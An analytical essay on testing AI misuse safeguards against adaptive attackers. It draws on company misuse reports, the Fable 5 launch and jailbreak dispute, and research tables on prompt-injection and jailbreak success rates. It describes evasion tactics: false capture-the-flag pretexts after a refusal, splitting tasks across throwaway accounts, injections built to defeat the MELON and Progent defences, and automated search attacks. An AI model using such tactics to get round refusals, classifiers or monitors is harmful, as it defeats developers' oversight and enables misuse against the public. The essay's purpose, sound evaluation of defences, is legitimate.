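An AI company might hide its safeguards to make it harder for attackers to adapt. A refusal is easy to see, and Anthropic notifies users of Fable 5 when a classifier blocks a request. Account monitoring is harder to notice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "invisible" for machine-learning systems whose ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system reacted to them. If a company bans an account days after the offending request, the owner may have trouble working out which request led to the ban, and so what to change.

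The comparison has two problems. First, Lojack worked because detection could send thieves to prison and put chop shops out of business, whereas someone who loses a free AI account may lose little. Second, AI safeguards usually apply to all users of a company's model, and attackers know whose model they are using. Even if they can't see how its safeguards work, they can learn that another company's model is easier to misuse, much as Mexican thieves learned to look for the same Ford across the state border.

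### Changes of tactic in company misuse reports

AI companies publish some of the misuse they find of their models, and these reports contain the most direct evidence of real attackers changing tactics. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), Google's threat intelligence group described an attacker, apparently linked to China, who asked its Gemini model for help finding weaknesses on a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking competition, and got useful answers. The attacker then used the same excuse for other requests. Because the change came right after a refusal, it's reasonable to read it as a response to the safeguard.

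Splitting a task makes each request look less suspicious. Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign, which Chu cites, described attackers who broke their intrusions into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude without the full context. They also told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had refused Russian-speaking criminals who asked outright for malicious programs, but had given them pieces of code they could assemble themselves. A classifier that judges each request separately may not flag any of these pieces. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

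New accounts make this kind of search harder. In June 2025, OpenAI described a malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. Monitoring each account separately would reveal only a short conversation about programming. But the developer had to keep opening accounts and carrying the work from one to the next, so the safeguard may still have slowed them down.

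Many attackers do much less than this. Google reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that state-backed groups had mostly tried simple rewording or jailbreaks found online, without success. In one case, an attacker pasted in a public jailbreak and asked for code to overload a website. Gemini refused, and the attacker abandoned the session. As far as Google could see, the attacker gave up, but they may have switched to another company's chatbot.

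It is hard to observe attackers moving to another model. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that some of the people it had banned were using several companies' models, and that it could see only its own part of their work. This doesn't show that a safeguard drove them away, because people also use several models for reasons such as price or quality. The use of open-weight models is even harder to observe. Their developers publish the model's parameters, which anyone can run on their own computers, so there may be no company with a log of what they do.

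Attackers have more reason to switch to another model when they lose little by switching. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 wrote code to demonstrate a software flaw. Anthropic checked that code and found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Someone who wanted only that code would have lost nothing by using one of those models instead. Attackers lose more by switching when a task can be done only by the strongest models, so a good safeguard is more likely to prevent harm there instead of displacing it.

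A known jailbreak becomes more dangerous when other attackers can copy it, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A secret jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for ease of access, but if its inventor posts it online, it gets the full score for that factor and becomes more serious overall. The score can also fall as other tools improve. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today it adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

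Of the ways attackers respond to a safeguard, waiting leaves the fewest traces. An attacker who finds a working technique may save it for a more valuable target, and one who is banned may stop for a few weeks. In a company's records, both look the same as giving up.

Misuse reports can't show how common any of these responses are, because companies choose which cases to publish and can choose only from those they detected. Suppose that 1,000 attackers run into a new safeguard. Of these, 500 give up, 200 move to another company's model and 300 find a new technique, but the company detects only 30 of those 300. The other 970 attackers seem to have stopped, so the company might conclude that the safeguard deterred 97% of attackers, when it actually deterred half. Attackers who adapt well are less likely to be detected, and therefore less likely to appear in a report.

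The reports usually can't show what caused a change either. Google's case is unusually clear because the refusal came first. The spies who split up their work may have done so after a direct request was refused, or they may have planned it from the start. The reports are still useful to testers. If one real attacker has used short-lived accounts to evade monitoring, a test that gives every attacker a single permanent account leaves out a known tactic.

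### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's first weeks show how much can happen to a safeguard soon after release, and how hard those events are to interpret. Before the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote at the time that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale.

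Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had got around Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, which Pliny said they had obtained using several AI agents. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the article doesn't include an independent check of the answers.

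Anthropic withdrew the model after a different report. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but that the company understood the government to have learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by leading AI companies.

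Anthropic later identified the source as the report by Amazon researchers. The company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained the additional classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said that no universal jailbreak was known at that point and opened a program for researchers to report new ones.

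None of this proves that the pre-launch tests were wrong. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, and by Anthropic's account both the public claim and the Amazon report fell well short of one. The later events therefore bear on a different estimand from the one the testers were estimating. But people outside the company reacted to those events, which the headline result did not cover. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours gives little basis for predicting how soon somebody will find a narrow one, or whether a government will consider it serious.

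The statement that no universal jailbreak was known by 30 June is also weaker evidence than it seems. The public had access to Fable 5 for only about three days before Anthropic turned it off. Expert testers kept working on it, but ordinary attackers had little time to learn what the safeguards blocked, try alternatives and share the results.

Even a short release can involve far more effort than a test. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of 100 million users spent ten hours trying to break it, their combined effort would match the 1,000 hours of the bounty. An hour of their effort would not be equivalent to an hour from paid specialists, who have different skills and incentives, and many users would repeat the same public tricks. Still, the comparison suggests that a test of this length involves only a small part of the effort attackers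 may put into breaking a popular model.

These events also don't show that criminals changed technique in response to the safeguards. Pliny is known for breaking new models, and the Amazon team were researchers. The public record doesn't include how many people were misusing Fable 5 before and after the new classifier, or what people did after it blocked their technique. The clearest documented response came from Anthropic, which changed the safeguard within weeks, so test results for the launch version no longer applied to the version people were using in July.

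### Cheap methods and ordinary drift

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on sophisticated mathematical attacks on machine-learning models, while real attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks. They reviewed all 88 papers on such attacks and defenses at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and compared them with cases from industry. For example, a security company's detector for phishing pages had produced no evidence of the carefully calculated attacks common in the research literature. The head of AI at Sophos, another security company, explained that calculating such an attack costs cybercriminals less than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without obvious common features.

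This is good evidence against assuming that every attacker will find the best possible attack. If most people paste in a public jailbreak and give up when it fails, a safeguard that blocks public jailbreaks may prevent much of the misuse, even though an expert could get past it. A test with only expert attackers would then underestimate how much misuse the safeguard prevents. Google's account of state-backed groups that tried public jailbreaks without success fits this view.

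But attackers who use simple methods can still adapt. They can claim to be in a hacking competition, open a new account or try another chatbot, none of which takes any mathematics. Apruzzese and colleagues describe security as a matter of economics, in which defenders increase the resources an attack requires and attackers decide which attacks are worth it. On that view, attackers use simple methods because they work. If a safeguard stops those methods, some people will give up and others will put in more effort, and we can't tell how many will do each from how popular simple methods are today. The paper also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Attacking an image classifier usually takes technical skill, whereas anyone who can write can try to talk a chatbot into something. AI agents can now do much of the technical work too, so sophisticated attacks may become easier.

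Some changes that follow a new safeguard have other causes. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish attacks from concept drift, in which a model's performance gets worse because the data change for reasons that may have nothing to do with an attacker. A chatbot may gain users, or its users may start using it for new kinds of work or pick up a new style of prompt. A more capable model may attract criminals who had no use for the old one. Any of these could change the number of attacks, or the share that succeed, in the same month that a new classifier is deployed.

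When a company chooses between safeguards, it matters whether attackers are responding to the safeguard or changing for other reasons. If more criminals arrive because the model has become better at programming, they will arrive whichever classifier the company picks. The forecasts for both classifiers will be too low, but the better one will probably still be better. A strategic response, however, depends on the classifier. If one classifier blocks a popular technique and sends its users to a more harmful one, while the other does not, the response can reverse the ranking.

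A company can try to separate a safeguard's effect from ordinary drift by comparing the system that got the safeguard with a similar one that didn't. Suppose harmful attempts fall from 1,000 to 600 a week on the first system and rise from 1,000 to 1,200 on the second. The company can't tell from these counts alone why attempts rose on the second system. If the rise is ordinary drift, the first system would also have reached 1,200 without the safeguard, so the safeguard prevented 600 attempts a week. If the extra 200 attempts came from attackers who had left the first system, there was no drift, and the safeguard removed 400 attempts a week from its own system but only 200 overall.

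Gonzalez-Navarro could distinguish displaced thefts from prevented ones in Mexico because thefts moved to neighbouring states but not to distant ones, which could serve as the comparison. Chatbots have no such comparison group, since an attacker can reach almost any of them from the same browser. Companies could learn more by comparing their records to see whether attackers who disappear from one service turn up on another, but they would still miss anyone who had switched to running an open-weight model at home.

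## Testing with attackers who adapt to the safeguard

A company can't watch attackers respond to a safeguard it hasn't released, but it can recruit or build attackers who respond during the test. These adaptive attackers study the new safeguard and look for anything that gets past it, instead of replaying attacks made on the old one. In the worked example with techniques A, B and C, they would soon have dropped A and settled on C, so the measured success rate would have been closer to 60% than to 6.8%.

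### How an adaptive test works

The testers first freeze the model, the classifier thresholds and the tool-permission rules until the test ends, so that the result describes one known version of the safeguard. They then tell the attackers how the safeguard works. The attackers try an attack and revise it based on what happens, repeating this until they succeed or use up their attack budget. In some tests the attackers learn only whether each attack worked, while in others they see the model's full reply or even the score that a classifier gave their input.

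The result is usually a rate for each goal. Testers should report it with the budget and what the attackers knew about the safeguard.

Testers usually cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify explaining the safeguard to the attackers, even though no company would explain it to criminals. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military codes, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key overnight, but it can't easily replace a whole system after the enemy captures a copy. Similarly, attackers can learn how an AI safeguard works from research papers, former employees or trial and error, and the company may need weeks to build another one. A test with informed attackers measures the protection that would remain after attackers learned how the safeguard works.

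Researchers learned to test this way from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change to the pixels that no person would notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and many researchers published defenses against this. Attackers normally use the classifier's internals to calculate how to change each pixel. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that most of the defenses they examined only disrupted that calculation, as Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. Attackers who found another way to do the calculation could still easily fool the classifiers. Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses. The designers had already run adaptive tests, according to Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *AutoDojo*, but the attackers in those tests had evidently not adapted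 well enough.

### Twelve published safeguards

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They tested 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these safeguards had reported attack success rates near zero. Each of the team's attacks was a loop in which the attacker proposed candidates, scored them by trying them on the protected system, selected the most promising, and updated its method before proposing more.

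They used four families of attack, which differ mainly in how the attacker comes up with new candidates:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would make a harmful answer more likely. They work poorly on text, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, and the researchers used them against only one safeguard.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an attack, reads the reply and its score, and gets five tries per session. Training then adjusts the model to write more of what scored well. The researchers also gave this model the part of each paper that explained the safeguard.
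- In search attacks, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, somewhat as a breeder selects plants. A second model grades each failure from 1 to 10, since a plain "failed" doesn't reveal which attempts came close. Each search could query the protected system up to 800 times.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 safeguards. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% on a static test to 96% when the attacks used search. The next table gives the share of prompt injection scenarios in which an attack succeeded, for two models with and without some of the safeguards.

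| Safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| User's request repeated after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (a classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (a classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a second run of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a safeguard, so testing on that model would have given a 0% success rate for any safeguard, even one that did nothing. Under the search attack, PromptGuard made no difference on GPT-5 Mini, while PIGuard reduced the success rate by 26 points there and by 29 points on Gemini. PIGuard therefore gives some protection, though far less than its static score of 0% suggests. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed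 from 74% to 39%.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, whereas the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it counts up to several hundred people as one attacker, while the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. On the other hand, nobody had told the participants that the systems might have safeguards. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, they would have known how any safeguards worked.

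The researchers measured how much it helps an attacker to know how the safeguard MELON works. MELON runs an agent twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material and not from the user. An attacker who knows this can try to write an injection that works only in the real run. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search for a working injection succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, a benefit an operator would lose as soon as attackers worked out how MELON operates.

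More information doesn't always make an attacker stronger, though. Ma and colleagues built an automated attacker that normally receives only the success rate of each injection. It succeeded in 28.0% of cases against the PIGuard classifier with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. When they also gave it PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%. It had focused on getting text past the classifier, and the text that got through was worse at persuading the agent. An attacker can always ignore the extra information, so the drop reflects a poor search, not a benefit of disclosure. Testers can guard against this by running the attack with and without the extra information and reporting the higher success rate.

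### Three Claude models

Newer models are much more resistant, but the difference between static and adaptive attacks remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A jailbreak counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

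The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or putting it into a role-play template. In the persuasion attack, an attacker model rewrote each request once to make it sound more acceptable, without feedback from the target. The strongest attack was a tree search. An attacker model wrote several versions of a request, received the target's replies, dropped the least promising versions and developed the others, for up to three rounds.

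| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, per request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, per request | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Testing with only static disguises would have missed most of the weakness. Measured per request, tree search was at least eight times as effective as the static disguises on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective on Fable 5. The raw rates for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor of 50, but they aren't directly comparable because the static rate is per attempt and the tree search rate is per request. Each request was tried in six disguises, which gave 46,956 attempts, and 80 of them succeeded. Those 80 successes covered at most 80 different requests, or 1.0% of the total. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.2% for Fable 5.

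Fable 5's advantage comes partly from not replying. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that under tree search the two models differ mostly in how often they decline to answer. A deployer who wants to know how much harm gets through should still use the lower success rate, which counts all attempts, because declining is part of what a safeguard is for. The rate among answered requests becomes important if the developer later makes the model less cautious to reduce false refusals.

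Fable 5.1 appears weaker than its predecessor, especially against persuasion, where attacks succeeded 18 times as often. A better attacker could have produced some or all of the increase, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and with a different attacker model. The first two models faced a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with its refusals removed, while Fable 5.1 faced a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8. The model that guided the tree search also changed.

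Franco gives two reasons to think that the newer attacker doesn't explain all of the difference in results. A stronger attacker should have improved all the attacks about equally, but tree search's success rate rose much less than persuasion's. It also shouldn't have made any category safer, yet tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests as before. These arguments are suggestive, but the persuasion attack gets only one try and no feedback, so it depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. A newer model that writes better might improve most on that attack. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so, and until then each result reflects both the model and the attacker.

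The tests also cover only the three models themselves, without the filters and monitoring that a company may put around them, so the results probably overstate how often the same attacks would succeed against a fully protected product.

### A safeguard that held

Adaptive attackers can't defeat every safeguard. Nasr and colleagues left out safeguards that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The 12 safeguards they tested mostly try to recognize malicious text or make the model ignore it. Other safeguards restrict what the agent may do, however persuasive the text is.

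In Progent, one of these safeguards, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and how. A simple program checks every action against the rules. If the user asks for a summary of their inbox, the rules might allow the agent to read messages but not to send any. An injection that persuades the agent to forward a password would fail because the program would block the email. Progent's weak point is that the language model can loosen the rules while the agent works, based partly on what the agent has read.

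Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attacked that weak point. They hand-wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping the language model would change the rules to allow it. They ran each test three times on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. The percentages are shares of injection cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

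| Tasks | No safeguard, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less than the original attack, so it was poorly adapted. An attacker who chose the better of the two attacks for each kind of task would have succeeded 4.8% of the time on average, with rates of 3.7% in banking and 10.8% in messaging. That average is a more useful estimate than 2.6%, though it is still low.

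Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording was too gentle. It may have made the attack look harmless to the model that writes the rules, but also made the agent less likely to act on it. They didn't run the new attack on an agent without Progent, which would have shown whether it worked at all. The test was also small, with eight user tasks of each kind, and used a weak agent, Qwen2.5-7B. The office tasks contributed nothing to the comparison, because this agent followed none of the injections there even without a safeguard. The researchers also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They are open about these limits and call their result preliminary.

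In a harder test, Ma and colleagues used an automated attacker that revised its injections over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a safeguard. Two different adaptive attackers have now had little success against Progent, which is considerably better evidence than either test alone.

Strict rules can also stop useful work. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent completed 45.2% of the users' tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller loss on similar tasks, at most 7 percentage points, possibly because a stronger model wrote the rules. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the two agents they tested completed 46.7% and 36.7% of their tasks without Progent and fewer than 7% with it, even with no attack.

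### What a failed attack can prove

An adaptive test comes closer than a static one to the attacker's best response. To see what it estimates, let V(s, b) be the share of goals that the best possible attacker could achieve against safeguard s with budget b. The testers' attackers will find some of the attacks that work, but perhaps not all. Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, then,

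measured success rate ≤ V(s, b)

If the attackers find an attack that works, the safeguard has a weakness, whatever later tests of the same version show. If they find nothing, the safeguard may be strong or they may have missed a weakness. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a safeguard is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same argument about dangerous capabilities. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The 5% result correctly measured what the first testers could get the model to do, but treating it as an upper limit on what anyone could get it to do would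 have been badly wrong.

Attacks that score as successes still need checking, because automated attackers optimize for a score and can sometimes raise it without achieving the goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text. This made the model more likely to echo the phrase and raised the score, but it was not evidence of a real weakness. For this reason, the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

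Failed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as a recent experiment at Google DeepMind shows. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents develop prompt injections for 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. In the main comparison, four Gemini models took turns attacking Gemini 4 Argon. The three weaker attackers failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget of up to 320.

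Suppose that the researchers had stopped after one of the weaker attackers. With no successes in 100 scenarios, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3%:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

That is valid for this attacker on similar scenarios, but it doesn't cover a better attacker, who succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of queries. Testing more scenarios would have lowered the 3% without making it any more relevant to Gemini 4 Argon, because a confidence interval accounts for random variation in which scenarios were sampled, but not for the choice of attacker.

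Kurakin and colleagues tested injected instructions that asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. They wanted to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all. A model might resist more often if the action were obviously harmful, and the researchers had also turned off the safeguards outside the model. The 34% figure therefore doesn't predict how Google's products would perform, but the effect of changing the attacker is still clear.

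Even a skilled attacker model can be weak in a test if it refuses to write attacks, as many language models do. In early trials for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 declined about 85% of such requests, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a separate attacker model. That model still refused three times in a pilot of 15 conversations, each time when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks and may have looked more resistant than it was. Owiredu-Ashley also saw attacker models drift away from their goal during long conversations. Testers who don't read the transcripts could easily count these attacker failures as successes for the safeguard.

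Testers may also underestimate attackers by making them start from scratch on every goal. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker began without a list of known strategies. The target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker couldn't keep what it learned, but in only 5% when the attacker added each successful strategy to a shared list and used the list in later scenarios. Real attackers also share methods that work, so a test that prevents this may greatly understate how often they succeed.

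Testers can check for these problems by running the attacker on a system without the safeguard, or on one with a known weakness, to confirm that it finds attacks when they exist. They can include the old static attacks among its starting candidates, since an adaptive attacker that does worse than a fixed list isn't finding the best response. They can also use several attackers of increasing strength. If the success rate keeps rising with the attacker's strength, as it did against Gemini 4 Argon, an even stronger attacker will probably find more attacks. These checks make some explanations of a failed search less likely, but they don't prove that the system is safe.

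### Attackers with more than anyone has

An adaptive test can also be too pessimistic. Testers often give their attackers full knowledge of the safeguard, detailed feedback and unlimited queries, but few criminals have all of these. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether anyone could break a safeguard, not how hard it would be. In the formula for H(s), the share q that a group of attackers achieves depends on that group's budget, so a test with a much larger budget can overstate q, even if it underestimates what the best possible attacker could achieve.

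Eykholt and colleagues argue that such generous assumptions have held back useful safeguards. One of their examples is a published attack on a hospital monitoring system that looks for staff who open patient records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides one improper access among many others. The attack requires full access to the monitoring model and at least partial knowledge of the week's accesses, which number about 82,000. By their count, even partial knowledge means about 25,000 accesses, but a doctor would see only about 140 patients in a week. Someone with full access to the monitoring system would probably be on the technical staff and could get around it more simply.

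They also object that these tests evaluate the model in isolation. In a real system, the hundreds of queries an attacker needs for practice may look nothing like normal use, so the operator can notice and stop them before an attack succeeds. A test that gives the attacker unlimited, uninterrupted practice excludes this protection.

How far the objection applies depends on where attackers can practise. Anthropic can see every attempt by a jailbreaker who sends Claude 300 variations of a harmful request. Someone planning a prompt injection can often buy the same assistant that the victim uses, connect it to their own inbox and practise there. The provider may still see those attempts, but the victim won't. If the model is open-weight, attackers can practise without the developer seeing any of it. A large budget of undisturbed queries is therefore realistic for only some attacks.

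Unlimited budgets also make it harder for a company to choose between safeguards. If attackers eventually break all the candidates, the test ranks them as equally bad, even if one takes an afternoon to break and another takes a year. That difference matters a great deal for most kinds of misuse, because many people would give up long before a year had passed.

The main reply is that some harms are so large that even one success is unacceptable. In a made-up example, casual attackers pursue 10,000 harmful goals and achieve 1% of them, while an organised group pursues 10 and achieves half. If each success does one unit of harm, as in petty fraud, casual attackers cause 100 units and the organised group causes 5, so the company should care mostly about typical attackers with typical budgets. But if the organised group wants help with a weapon, and each of its successes does 1,000 units of harm,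 it causes 5,000 units to the casual attackers' 100, and a test with average attackers would miss most of the harm.

This justifies testing against strong attackers when the risk is catastrophic, but not against attackers stronger than any that exist. Even a state agency has a limited budget, so testers should aim to do at least as well as the most capable group that is likely to try. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could do this in principle, especially if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are largely secret. They also consider it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important ways to cause harm.

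An adaptive test also fixes some choices that real attackers can make. Its attackers can change technique, but they can't move to another company's model, wait for a better moment or decide that the attack isn't worth the trouble. The testers assign them a goal and a target and pay them to keep trying. In H(s), the test therefore helps estimate q for an attacker who has already chosen this system, but not n, the number of harmful goals that people will pursue on it after the safeguard makes each one harder to achieve.

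## Measuring the effort an attack takes

The success rate in an adaptive test depends on when the testers stop. If they record how much effort went into each success, they can plot the share of goals achieved against attempts, hours or money. A deployer can then look up the success rate for a realistic amount of effort. If account monitoring reliably bans people after ten suspicious attempts, the relevant rate is the one at ten attempts, or at more than ten if banned users can easily open new accounts.

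Effort is also a better candidate for a stable quantity than the mix of past attacks. In the example with techniques A, B and C, suppose that one attempt takes 10 minutes with A, an hour with B and two hours with C. If attempts are independent,

expected effort per success = effort per attempt ÷ success rate per attempt

| Technique | Effort per success, old safeguard | Effort per success, new safeguard |
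|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| B | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| C | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

With the new safeguard, the fastest attack takes 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 20 minutes, ten times as long. Testers could work this out before release without knowing how many people had used each technique. When attackers move from A to C, the forecast of 6.8% fails but the time estimate still holds. It would fail if someone found a faster technique or a quicker way to use C. Testers also can't use the estimate to predict how many attackers will spend the extra time, which depends on what the attackers want.

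### Claude Opus 4.5 over a hundred attempts

Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two would have been higher:

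1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38.2%

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99.2%

Assuming that attempts are independent slightly overestimates attackers' success after ten attempts and greatly overestimates it after a hundred, when 37% of goals were still unachieved. Of the goals unachieved after the first ten attempts, attackers achieved about 44% in the next 90. That is roughly 0.65% per attempt, about a seventh of the success rate on the first try.

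One explanation is that some goals are harder than others. If 37% of goals were impossible and each attempt at the others had about a 7.5% chance of success, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. These are almost exactly the rates Gray Swan measured.

Correlated attempts could produce the same curve. An attacker who tries a hundred variations on one idea will fail a hundred times if the idea is bad. Suppose all goals are equally hard, but for each goal there is a 63% chance that the attacker knows a technique that can work. If the attacker knows one, each attempt succeeds about 7.5% of the time. Otherwise, every attempt fails. This gives the same success rates as before.

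An attacker who achieves 63% of the goals may have failed at the rest because they are impossible or because the attacker ran out of ideas. If the remaining goals are impossible, a second attacker with a separate set of techniques would achieve none of them. If the first attacker ran out of ideas, the second would achieve 63% of what remains, for a total of about 86%. Testers could distinguish these cases by having several attackers try the same goals and publishing the results for each goal.

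The spread of possible outcomes also depends on whether the targeted agents respond alike. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the document of test results that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, the average number of successes is 47. The actual number will usually be close to that if the agents respond independently, but if they all respond alike, the email works on all thousand or on none.

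These figures come from a static test that allowed many attempts. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic explains that the measurement at one, ten and a hundred attempts used attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. The figures are sometimes mistaken for the results of an adaptive test. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, credit them to Shade, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker.

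Shade's own results for Opus 4.5 are lower. In coding tasks, with the model allowed to reason at length before acting, Shade's attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the rate after 200 would be about 45%, so this curve also flattens. Against the older Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 17.7% and 70.0%. The lower rates for Opus 4.5 don't show that adaptive attacks are weaker than fixed ones, because the two tests used different tasks.

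Anthropic also ran a browser test in which an attacker got 100 attempts at each environment. It reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% succeeded with new safeguards. These are shares of all attacks, so they aren't comparable to the 63% of goals achieved after 100 attempts.

### Figures for newer models

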